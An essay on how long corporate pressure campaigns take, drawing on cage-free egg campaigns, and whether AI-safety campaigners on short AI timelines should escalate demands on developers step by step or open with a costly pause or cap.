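# How long corporate campaigns take, compared with AI timelines

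## Campaign cycles, costly demands and AI timelines

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a named company to adopt a specific policy. Campaigners may negotiate with the company, publicise its practices, protest at its premises or call a boycott. Animal-welfare groups have used this method since the 1990s to change how restaurants and grocers buy eggs and meat. People worried about AI now use it against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

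Corporate campaigns can be slow. McDonald's (2015) announced in September 2015 that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would switch entirely to cage-free eggs within ten years. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research much sooner than that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 10 November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this in 2027 below one half, though not far below. If an AI company made a promise today with the same ten-year deadline as McDonald's, it would fall due at the end of 2036.

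### How a corporate campaign works

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if the company refuses. A company that reasons this way gives in when it expects to lose less by complying than by refusing. Campaigners can therefore improve their odds by asking for less or threatening more, and most of the practical work of a campaign goes into deciding how much to ask for and how much harm to threaten.

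Campaigners begin by choosing a demand. *Better for Animals* (2025), an evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities, concludes that campaigns do best when the demand is simple, tangible and easy to audit. The reviewers are only moderately confident of this, and part of their case rests on expert opinion. A cage-free demand is easy to check because anyone who visits a barn can see whether it has cages. The Better Chicken Commitment, a standard for chickens raised for meat, is harder to explain to the public and to enforce because it covers stocking density, housing, slaughter method, breed and outside verification.

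Campaigners next choose a target. Large buyers attract them because one decision moves so much product. Fortune (2015) reported that the average American would eat about 258 eggs that year, while the catering company Aramark would buy 230 million, enough for nearly 900,000 people at that rate. Campaigners also study what a company fears. In *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, Woods (2019) interviewed practitioners at 21 activist organisations and traced 60 campaigns against 48 corporations. Her interviewees placed companies on a scale from "public-driven", meaning sensitive about reputation, to "profit-driven". Embarrassment works on public-driven companies, while activists turn to boycotts, lawsuits and regulators against profit-driven ones.

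Nineteen of those 21 practitioners said their organisations want to talk to a company before they campaign against it in public. David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League, an animal-welfare group known for its cage-free campaigns, described this stage to Animal Charity Evaluators. The group emails the leaders of many companies at once, mentions competitors that have already adopted the policy, and asks what the company plans to do. Often nobody answers, but the group can later say truthfully that it tried to approach the company privately first.

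If the talks fail, activists apply public pressure and gradually increase it. Those whom Woods interviewed start with reports, petitions, social media posts and mass emails, then move to leaflets and advertising, and then to protests outside shops or headquarters. Some go on to blockades, litigation or legislation. They keep the stronger tactics in reserve because they do not expect an early settlement. Negotiations may continue in private throughout. *THL's David and Goliath Story*, an account of The Humane League's campaigns, describes how paid staff pick the targets, do the research and negotiate, while volunteers supply the public outrage.

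Activists call this rising pressure escalation, but the word can refer to tactics or to demands. A campaign escalates its tactics when it presses harder for the same demand. The dispute about AI companies is about escalating demands, which means making a more costly demand after the company has met an earlier one. A campaign can escalate its tactics a great deal without ever doing this.

When a company gives in, it usually issues a public pledge with a deadline, and campaigners then check whether it follows through. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on corporate outreach, a cage-free egg pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all the eggs it uses come from cage-free farms. Advocates confirm this from company reports, from suppliers or through third-party audits. If a company stalls, the campaign can start again. The grocery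 group Ahold Delhaize postponed its 2025 cage-free deadline, became the target of a new campaign, and then committed to a new deadline of 2032.

### The four intervals of a campaign cycle

One round of this process, from the making of a demand to its fulfilment, is a campaign cycle, or step. Together with the wait before the next demand, it divides into four intervals:

- Demand to pledge: the time from the campaigners' first request to the company's public promise. It depends on how much pressure they can bring and how much the company stands to lose. One environmental organisation told Woods that it can take anywhere from a year to several years just to get a real dialogue going.
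- Pledge to deadline: the time the company allows itself. At McDonald's this was ten years, and Strom (2015), in *McDonalds Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage Free Hens*, gave a physical reason for it. The chain used more than 4% of all the eggs produced in the United States, and fewer than 10% of the country's laying hens were then cage-free.
- Deadline to actual compliance: zero if the company delivers on time, negative if it finishes early, and possibly years if it does not. Ahold Delhaize's new date implies a delay of seven years.
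- Compliance, or pledge, to the next demand: the time campaigners let pass before they ask for more. Unlike the other intervals, this one is largely theirs to choose.

The claim that campaigns take "a decade per step" could refer to several of these intervals, which differ greatly in length. It might mean the ten years between a pledge and its deadline, the longer period from the first request to cage-free eggs on the shelf, or the time between one concession and the next. McDonald's adopted a standard in 2000 that gave hens more space than the industry norm, and it pledged to go cage-free fifteen years later. That gap is weak evidence of how fast a company can be moved, because the company's announcement doesn't show when anyone began asking for the larger concession.

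The time between a pledge and its deadline also doesn't always reflect how long the work takes. Faunalytics cautions that many companies set deadlines in response to campaign pressure, or adopt a customary date, without a realistic schedule. Egg producers did have to build or convert barns. An AI company that agrees to postpone training a model has nothing comparable to build and could in principle comply the same day, though winning that promise might still take a long time.

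Campaigners also do not have to wait for companies to fulfill one demand before making the next. Animal advocates launched the Better Chicken Commitment in 2016, when most cage-free pledges were new or had not yet been made and their most common deadline was nine years away. Advocates then pursued both demands at the same time.

Overlap changes the arithmetic a good deal. Let *p* be the time from demand to pledge, *d* the time from pledge to deadline, *s* the delay after the deadline, and *g* the gap before the next demand. If campaigners wait for compliance each time, *n* steps take

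*n*(*p* + *d* + *s*) + (*n* − 1)*g*.

If they make each new demand a time *g* after the previous pledge, and every step has the same intervals, the last step is complete after

*np* + (*n* − 1)*g* + *d* + *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each pledge takes one year to win and has a deadline ten years later, that companies comply on time, and that campaigners pause for one year before seeking the next pledge. If the steps run in strict sequence, with each pause starting after companies comply, three steps take 35 years. If the steps overlap, with each pause starting once a pledge is won, they take 15 years, and campaigners have all three pledges after five.

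Moving on to the next demand once a company pledges saves time, but campaigners do not yet know whether the company will keep its word, and they have to police old promises while they fight for new ones. They have reason to worry, because by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025. Overlapping the campaigns also does not shorten the final step. If the aim is to have a limit in force before AI reaches some dangerous level of capability, companies have to be complying with the last and most costly demand by then, not just pledging to.

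### Cheap commitments and costly constraints

A cheap commitment is a promise that costs the company little. An AI developer makes one when it publishes a safety policy describing which dangers it will test its models for and how it will respond to the results. Writing the policy takes staff time, and publishing it gives rivals almost no advantage.

A costly constraint is a binding limit that makes a company lose revenue, speed or market position. Delaying a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, is a clear example, because the product comes out later and competitors who did not delay may release theirs first. Lifland and colleagues ask for a costly constraint on the whole industry. They want it to pause frontier development or at least to "pace" it, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

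Many demands fall somewhere in between. In March 2015, according to Fortune, Dunkin' Donuts pledged to raise the cage-free share of its US eggs from 5% to 10% by the following year, and to consider whether it could eventually reach 100%. The company had to pay for the five-point increase, but could agree to consider the rest at almost no cost. That second commitment was probably more valuable to the campaigners, because it put their full demand on the company's agenda.

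When the cost falls also matters. A pledge with a ten-year deadline costs a company little when it is announced and becomes expensive only as the company carries it out. Safety policies can work the same way. A developer might publicly promise to halt development if a model proves too dangerous, and the promise would cost it nothing until a model does. Whether such a promise counts as cheap or costly depends on what obeying it would cost and whether anyone can make the company obey, rather than on how easily it was obtained or what it says.

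US producers told researchers that cage-free housing costs at least 8% to 19% more than conventional housing, according to Faunalytics, so a restaurant chain can estimate how much cage-free eggs would add to the price of a breakfast. An AI developer has no comparable figure for how much a delay would hurt it, because that depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

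Much of the argument about timing depends on when "transformative AI" arrives. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change in these measures after the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

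This defines transformative AI by its effects on society, which makes its arrival hard to date. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the competing definitions, acknowledges that there are plausible examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, but argues that it is far from obvious what it would take for such advances to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecaster who predicts transformative AI for a given year may not know until long afterward whether the prediction was right.

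Forecasters therefore tend to predict narrower milestones that they can describe more exactly. The AI Futures Project uses several. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher milestone applies a similar test to research. A later milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task. Forecasters use these milestones as stand-ins for social transformation because they expect an AI that can do AI research to speed up everything that comes after it.

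Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), measures automation differently, by asking what would happen to progress in a field if all the people left it. At "adequacy", the machines could continue the work by themselves, however badly. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", progress would speed up without the people. She guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. More generally, she argues that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Two forecasters who name 2027 and 2030 may therefore disagree only about the definition.

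People with short timelines think transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years, but a different date may matter most to a campaigner. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a guide to choosing which event to forecast, discusses a "point of no return", the day when people working to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them by much. This is close to what a campaign deadline should be, but it is the vaguest of the candidate events. People may lose that ability gradually, and forecasting the loss requires forecasting the narrower events first.

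### Two questions and three answers

If campaigners can complete several cycles before AI reaches the milestone that worries them, they can largely keep to the usual practice of incremental campaigning, with a more costly demand in each cycle. If they can't, it is still unclear whether they should start with the costly demand, because it may fail and achieve less than a modest demand that succeeds.

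Uncertainty about the dates makes planning harder. Mowshowitz argues that it is a mistake to assume more time than 2027 allows, and also a mistake to stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if events take longer. The AI Futures Project's forecast also holds only if nobody slows development substantially, so a campaign that did slow it would push the date back and might leave time for steps that did not fit before.

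Some people would escalate step by step, securing low-cost commitments first and using each to support the next demand. Others would demand costly constraints from the start, because there may be time for only one full campaign cycle and they would not want to use it on a minor concession. Still others would build their strength first and make the costly demand only when they can win it.

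## The case for escalating step by step

People who want to gradually raise their demands on AI companies cite the record of farm-animal campaigns. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* counted more than 200 US companies that had promised since early 2015 to stop using eggs from caged hens. These included all of the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. By 2025 more than 3,400 companies worldwide had promised to use only cage-free eggs, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025).

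In 2023 some people from animal advocacy proposed that AI safety groups copy these methods. They pointed out that companies had kept 88% of the cage-free promises then due. By early 2026 that figure was down to 64%. They also cited opponents of the death penalty, who had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and the pressure that had probably hurried Starbucks and other chains into Fair Trade certification. These examples are evidence that pressure can change what companies do, but weaker evidence that a small demand should come first, since a campaign can succeed without starting small.

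The proposal also pointed out that the AI safety movement had nothing like The Humane League's professional campaigners between its research bodies and its new protest groups. The research bodies, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised on policy. The protest groups, such as PauseAI, wanted to halt the training of the most powerful models. They made radical demands but used mild tactics, and they had few supporters. One British petition that the Campaign for AI Safety publicised had 38 signatures, at a time when a petition from The Humane League UK had almost 375,000.

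In *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024), Tyler Johnston, who had worked on campaigns at The Humane League, introduced an organisation that uses public advocacy to press AI companies to govern themselves more strictly. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes AI coding agents and had told the public almost nothing about how it would assess their risks.

The 2023 proposal also called for research into which demands to choose. Policy institutes had published many ideas for governing AI, but campaigners need to know which of them a company might accept and how the public would react. The proposal suggested drawing up a long list of possible demands, narrowing it down and testing messages on the public. It also warned against studying the question for too long. The Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity, spent about a year on desk research into which fish to help, in which country and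 how, and later thought it could have roughly halved that time by visiting farms sooner. A small early campaign likewise shows which demands companies take seriously, at a stage when mistakes still do little harm.

### What a small first win can do

The case for escalating step by step rests on four claims. A small group can win a small demand. Winning it shows that pressure works and trains the campaigners. A specific promise is easier to check than a vague one. And nobody can verify some of the more burdensome constraints until the company has made easier concessions, such as giving outsiders access.

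Small groups have won against large companies. Open Philanthropy provided most of the money for the US cage-free campaigns through $3 million in grants split between four organisations. One advocate recalls, without having checked, that The Humane League UK won about 50 commitments in its first year with one employee, mostly by asking for things nobody had asked for before.

But going cage-free was a large demand. *Corporate Campaigns*, a research report on how much animal advocates should ask for, cites an estimate that the US industry would have to invest $6 billion to move from cages to cage-free housing. Distant deadlines made it easy to promise. So the record supports asking for something large with a distant deadline at least as well as it supports asking for something small, but campaigners with short AI timelines can't offer a distant deadline.

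Johnston applied the idea to the size of the company rather than the size of the demand. He reasoned that a campaign needs resources in proportion to its target's size, and that Cognition, unlike the largest developers, was too small to ignore a campaign. He said animal advocacy groups had grown the same way, getting local restaurants to drop foie gras before taking on McDonald's. A critic replied that Cognition built on other companies' models, and that much of the danger came from the developers who trained them. Beating a small company may give campaigners practice and a reputation, but they still have to win their first concession from a frontier developer.

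*A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) provides the best evidence that one concession leads to another. The study followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Some of them began to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject, and the study matched each of these with a company that had been about equally likely to do so but had not. It then compared how the two groups treated shareholders' proposals on social issues. A company could try to keep a proposal off the ballot, let shareholders vote on it, or concede. Companies with a new report or committee became more receptive than their matches, and the difference was still there four years later.

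In Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), King, one of the three researchers, explains why a gesture might have this effect. To write the report, a company has to hire people who understand the subject, often former activists, who then champion the cause inside the company. *Corporate Campaigns* adds that activists outside a company can attack it more easily when they can show that it doesn't live up to a value it proclaims. If an AI developer has published a safety policy, its critics can hold it to that policy.

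These results give campaigners only limited support. Companies lose little by letting shareholders vote, because the votes are almost never binding and only four of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest US companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. Activists' demands for the reports weren't usually why companies adopted them, either. McDonnell and colleagues found 194 proposals that asked for such a report, but only three companies that first published one in the following year. Most companies seem to have adopted the reports and committees to defend themselves against pressure in general, so the study is better evidence about the effect of sustained pressure than about the effect of winning a small demand.

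There is even less evidence that victories train campaigners. Coefficient Giving describes animal groups becoming more professional from the early 2000s, but says new philanthropic money made this possible. Funders could pay to train AI campaigners in the same way without waiting for a victory.

Another reason to start small is what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request may become more likely to agree to a larger one. But the opposite technique, called door-in-the-face, also works. *Foot in the Door to Nowhere?*, an essay by an animal advocate who objects to starting small, describes a telephone fundraising job in which callers asked for $600, almost always heard no, and then asked for $50. The essay reports that research finds the two techniques equally effective, and the Sentience Institute, which studies how social movements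 succeed, leaves open which one works better for animal advocates. Both techniques provide little evidence about how a board of directors would decide whether to delay a model.

The argument about specific promises is sounder. Johnston saw at The Humane League that food companies would happily promise to "strive" for animal welfare but were much more reluctant to accept a named standard. Campaigners with a standard and a date can expose a company that misses them, and animal groups built tools for this after companies missed their deadlines. But this is a reason to prefer specific demands, which can still be very costly to a company. A promise not to train any model above a certain size before a certain date is both costly and entirely specific, and it may be easier to explain to the public than a testing policy.

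Verification gives the strongest reason for going in order. *Corporate Campaigns* observes that a campaign is futile if the company has no way to do what it asks. A campaign to stop hatcheries killing male chicks would have failed ten years earlier because the alternatives were still in development. A costly AI constraint may be similarly premature if nobody can check it. One example is a waiting period, a set time during which a company may not use a new model to help build its successors. The company would keep or break that promise internally, so campaigners would first need someone inside to check, perhaps embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's.

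Even this argument applies to only some constraints, because anyone can see whether a company has postponed a public release. Access does have to be in place before a waiting period starts, but campaigners don't have to win it in a separate campaign. The Better Chicken Commitment combines changes to farming and outside verification in one demand, and an AI demand could do the same.

Winning disclosure, the first step, may also be hard, and it could take much longer than a campaigner expects. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 podcast *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, Johnston discussed the OpenAI Files, an investigation of the company, and OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics.

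### Fitting the steps into less time

Step-by-step escalation is no use if it ends too late, and people who favour it have suggested ways to speed it up. When Johnston himself explained the choice of Cognition, he said that campaigners have less time with AI than they had with farm animals and that he wanted to scale up quickly.

Campaigners can shorten each step by setting earlier deadlines, since AI companies, unlike farms, don't have to rebuild barns to comply. They can also spend less time preparing. AI safety groups have tended to be short of experienced people and animal groups short of money, so the 2023 proposal included having AI funders pay animal groups to lend campaigners to AI safety groups. That would save time on the first campaign, but it also weakens the claim that campaigners need an easy victory to learn from.

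Campaigners can even win a promise before anyone has settled its details. When animal groups began asking for slower-growing chickens, they didn't know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use, by 2024, breeds approved by a certifier, Global Animal Partnership, which was waiting for the results of research with the University of Guelph. Johnston wanted a similar body for AI, so that a developer could promise to run whatever tests that body approved and publish the results. This would have solved a problem in 2023, when campaigners who wanted outside audits could not yet say what the audits should contain or who should carry them out.

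Campaigners can also run several steps at once. The catering company Sodexo, as Fortune reported, promised in July 2012 to phase out gestation crates, the small pens that hold breeding pigs, by 2022. A month later it promised to switch its shell eggs to cage-free by July 2014. In February 2015 it extended the cage-free promise to liquid eggs, with a deadline of 2020, and said it would also eliminate veal crates by 2017. Sodexo therefore made new promises about seven years before the deadline for its first. These are the dates of the announcements, and the requests behind them may have begun much earlier.

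If campaigners run steps together, the later demand gets no help from the earlier win. Suppose that a demand for disclosure takes nine months from request to compliance, and that a costly constraint then takes another 18. In sequence, both are in force after 27 months. If campaigners press for both from the start, and winning the constraint takes no longer without the earlier victory, both are in force after 18. Pressing for both at once is still faster if the lack of that victory adds less than nine months. In general, going in sequence is faster only if the first win saves more time on the next demand than it took to achieve.

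Nobody seems to have measured that saving directly. McDonnell and colleagues found that companies were already more receptive in the year after they adopted a report or committee, which suggests that any benefit can arrive quickly. But the researchers measured how companies treated proposals, not how long campaigns lasted. The arithmetic also assumes that the costly demand can succeed without the earlier one. If a constraint can't be checked without disclosure, campaigners can ask for both together but still need the disclosure first.

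The remaining way to save time is to skip the demands that are easiest to meet and start with a moderate one. An AI campaign might first ask for a waiting period of a few weeks, with access for outsiders to check it, and ask for a longer one later. The history of British antislavery offers some support. According to the Sentience Institute, advocates first campaigned to abolish the transatlantic slave trade, because they thought the public would accept this more readily than the end of slavery itself and that it would greatly curtail the industry. After winning, they turned to slavery in the West Indies. The Institute takes this as evidence that a major reform builds momentum, and as weaker evidence about minor ones. The example is less encouraging about speed, since Parliament passed the two measures 26 years apart, in 1807 and 1833.

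### Whether an easy win uses up the pressure

Critics of gradual escalation worry that the first win will prevent later ones. A company that has made a promise that requires little of it can say that it is dealing with the problem, and the public may believe it. The Sentience Institute lists this among the arguments against welfare reforms, noting that companies could resist further change once they have improved their image at little cost.

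Experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, even activists, less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which is a problem for campaigners because they normally try to get a whole industry to sign. The experiments dealt with support for government rules, so they are most relevant to campaigners who hope that company promises will lead to laws.

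Other research points the other way. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) reports an experiment in which 1,520 Americans read about companies' cage-free promises, battery cages or traffic jams. Those who read about the promises did not differ significantly from either other group in their opposition to animal farming. Those who read about battery cages were slightly more opposed than those who read about traffic jams, by 0.17 standard deviations.

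Campaigners can also point to experience. The Sentience Institute cites an analysis of 1,617 social media comments on corporate welfare announcements, only three of which explicitly suggested that the reforms were enough. It also notes that European campaigners against genetically modified food won a series of concessions in the 1990s while public hostility kept growing, and the European Union eventually imposed a moratorium on the crops. American campaigners won less, and the United States imposed no moratorium. The European case shows that early wins need not end a campaign, but it doesn't show that they helped, because stronger public feeling in Europe could explain both the concessions and the moratorium.

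Cheap measures may even make stricter rules easier to introduce later. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt and by trying out policies that regulators could mandate. The argument suits his employer, the AI developer Anthropic, but regulators do have an easier job if a company has already shown that a rule is workable.

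The campaigners' main answer is that the danger depends on how they present a victory. In the British antislavery movement, smaller reforms such as an 11-hour limit on the enslaved workers' day appear to have built momentum. The Sentience Institute thinks it may have been crucial that advocates described the reforms as steps towards ending the industry and didn't exaggerate how much they helped. It adds that the industry's failure to carry out the reforms fully may also have mattered. An AI campaigner who followed this example would announce the next demand along with the victory and publicise every failure to keep the promise already made.

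However, a company that expects a larger demand to follow soon has less reason to accept the smaller one. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company gives in partly for the reward, and the most valuable reward is usually an end to the campaign. The company may also fear that giving in will mark it as an easy target. Johnston warns in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that adjusting the right incentives is harder than it seems. Campaigners could offer a truce of fixed length and use the time to press the company's rivals for the same promise. But once they have a truce with every frontier developer, they can only wait for it to run out, and a year is a long wait for anyone who expects to have only two or three years.

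## The case for demanding costly constraints at the outset

Campaigners who expect to have only two or three years can avoid a long truce by opening with the demand that matters most to them. Several groups already do this by asking for a pause, a freeze or a binding cap on AI development, and most now put the demand to governments rather than companies.

### Who asks for what

PauseAI, which began in 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries, wants a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write for the group that a binding international treaty should eventually secure the pause. PauseAI (2024) had already formally proposed that nobody be allowed to train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed.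 The limit would cover any model that has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. All members of the United Nations would sign, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would have to approve large training runs and new releases. The group also wants individual governments, above all the United States, to act at once. Frontier developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so these terms would now stop work on all their next models.

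The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its researchers have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. In a talk on it, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says the treaty has to be global because superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, no matter where it was built.

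The AI Futures Project would start with a pause and negotiate afterwards. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published the day before, on 30 November. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development "as soon as possible", to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. To pace development, the group prefers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research to blocking models that reach a certain level of capability.

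Irreplaceable is newer and aims at a broader public. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and labour unions founded it, and it launched in August 2026. On 20 October it held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that people took part across 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen of them stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, but they directed their demand at Congress. In Boston, students planned to gather at the State House. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that the organisers there wanted a national freeze on AI development and more public say in how companies develop AI and how government regulates it.

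These groups have a good reason to turn to governments. PauseAI concedes in its proposal that no company can be expected to risk its competitive position by pausing for long while others carry on. In terms of Baron and Diermeier's model, campaigners would have to threaten a developer with more harm than it would suffer by falling behind its rivals, and it is hard to imagine a boycott that could. A government can remove much of that risk by binding every company at once. Some activists still pressure the companies directly. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Michael Trazzi describes spending a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, after a one-day protest had struck him as too easy to ignore.

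### No time for a second round

If campaigners can complete only one campaign before AI reaches a dangerous level, their first demand is the only one they have time to win. A modest demand may then be a poor choice even if it is much more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have an 80% chance of winning a disclosure policy and that a binding cap would be worth 20 times as much. They should ask for the cap if they think their chance of winning it is above 4%.

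Starting with disclosure is worth more if there may be time for a second round. Suppose there is a 50% chance of having that time, and a 20% chance of winning the cap in the second round. Asking for the cap first is then better only if the chance of winning it at the outset exceeds 14%. (This ignores any second attempt by campaigners who asked for the cap first and failed.) The argument for asking for the cap first therefore depends heavily on short timelines. It also depends on campaigners having some real chance of winning the cap in one round, which short timelines make less likely.

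The AI Futures Project is well placed to use this argument because it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Irreplaceable is not, because it calls for a freeze now but has planned a campaign of more than three years. Its *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting supporters and 2027 for building a coalition. The group would then make AI an election issue in 2028, press a new president and Congress for legislation in 2029, and have binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, those rules would arrive at least two years after the first superhuman AI researcher.

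Lifland's other reason for asking for so much has less to do with when dangerous AI will arrive than with how long it will take to make it safe. The AI Futures Project thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the United States' lead over China is far too small for it to slow down alone for that long. Scher similarly thinks that if American companies raced ahead of China and then used their lead for safety work, they might have only a couple of months for it. If the work needs years, a string of short delays won't be enough, however quickly campaigners win them. Amodei seems to disagree. Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that the right choices within the United States could make the risk very small.

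A pause may also become harder to impose. PauseAI expects training costs to fall until somebody could build a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find it. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective. Da Rui and Fournes warn that governments lose leverage over AI companies as public services come to rely on those companies' systems. Campaigners who accept these points have reason to ask for the constraint early even if they expect to have 15 years.

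Some supporters of a pause say that forecasts should barely affect the choice of demand. They argue that a pause would help whether AI progress is fast or slow, and that people who change strategy with every new forecast tend to drop projects that would have succeeded later. This is a fair criticism of planning around a single date, but it doesn't show that a pause is the best first demand, because the chance of winning one still depends on how long campaigners have to build support.

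### Promises that fail when they start to cost

A developer's promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous becomes costly to keep once the company has a model more capable than any before it and rivals close behind. The company then has the strongest reason to reinterpret the promise, and developers have already weakened some of their earlier commitments. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, told Transformer that climate campaigners learned long ago not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He thinks some people in AI safety still treat certain companies as the good guys, although they are all in the same race.

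Pause advocates conclude that campaigners should not spend their effort on promises that AI developers would be tempted to break once keeping them became costly. They would conclude the same on long timelines, because the temptation does not depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. Short timelines do, however, reduce the chance of recovering from a breach. Campaigners could start again when Ahold Delhaize postponed its cage-free deadline, but if an AI developer breaks its promise at the critical moment, they may have no time to respond.

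But a demanding promise can fail in the same way. If a company agrees this year to pause training next year, it can change its mind before then, and it has more to gain by doing so than a company that promised only to publish a report. A constraint protects campaigners from this if it takes effect at once or if somebody outside the company can enforce it. A company is less likely to back out of a six-week delay that starts tomorrow than a two-year pause that starts when a model crosses some threshold. So this argument supports seeking immediate limits and laws more than it supports making large demands.

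### Asking for a pause and settling for less

Campaigners may also ask for a pause because they expect it to win them something smaller. A demand that sounds extreme can make other proposals look moderate, and politicians or companies may offer one of those to relieve the pressure. Fournes, who speaks for PauseAI, calls the pause instrumental. He says the group's real product is a large body of people who understand the risks and could also help win red lines, an international AI agency or ways to verify an agreement.

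The example today's campaigners cite most readily is the movement to freeze the nuclear arms race. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call in 1980 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg thought that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because they involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. A freeze on both sides was easier to understand. That year, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts districts backed the idea in a ballot, though Ronald Reagan carried all three districts in the presidential election. A little over two years after Forsberg's call, about a million people rallied in New York for a freeze.

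Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, and that Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. The two governments never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, which was a partial concession if the movement helped to bring it about. There are other possible explanations, including the change of leadership in Moscow in 1985. The freeze movement shows that a large and simple demand can attract mass support within about two years. But the first big agreement took seven years, and people with short AI timelines can't count on having that long.

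Opinion about AI seems to have shifted as well. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. In the November essay, Amodei still described a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would try one of 14 days. People who had asked for a pause might see these as partial concessions, but nobody has shown that their demands were the cause. Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had said publicly in September that "we need to slow down".

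Psychologists have tested the door-in-the-face technique more directly. In *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Among students who heard only the zoo request, 17% agreed. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request, which suggests that people were responding to a concession from the person who had made the larger one. If AI campaigns work the same way, PauseAI would have to make the smaller request itself, because its larger demand would not produce this effect for a policy institute that asked for audits the following week.

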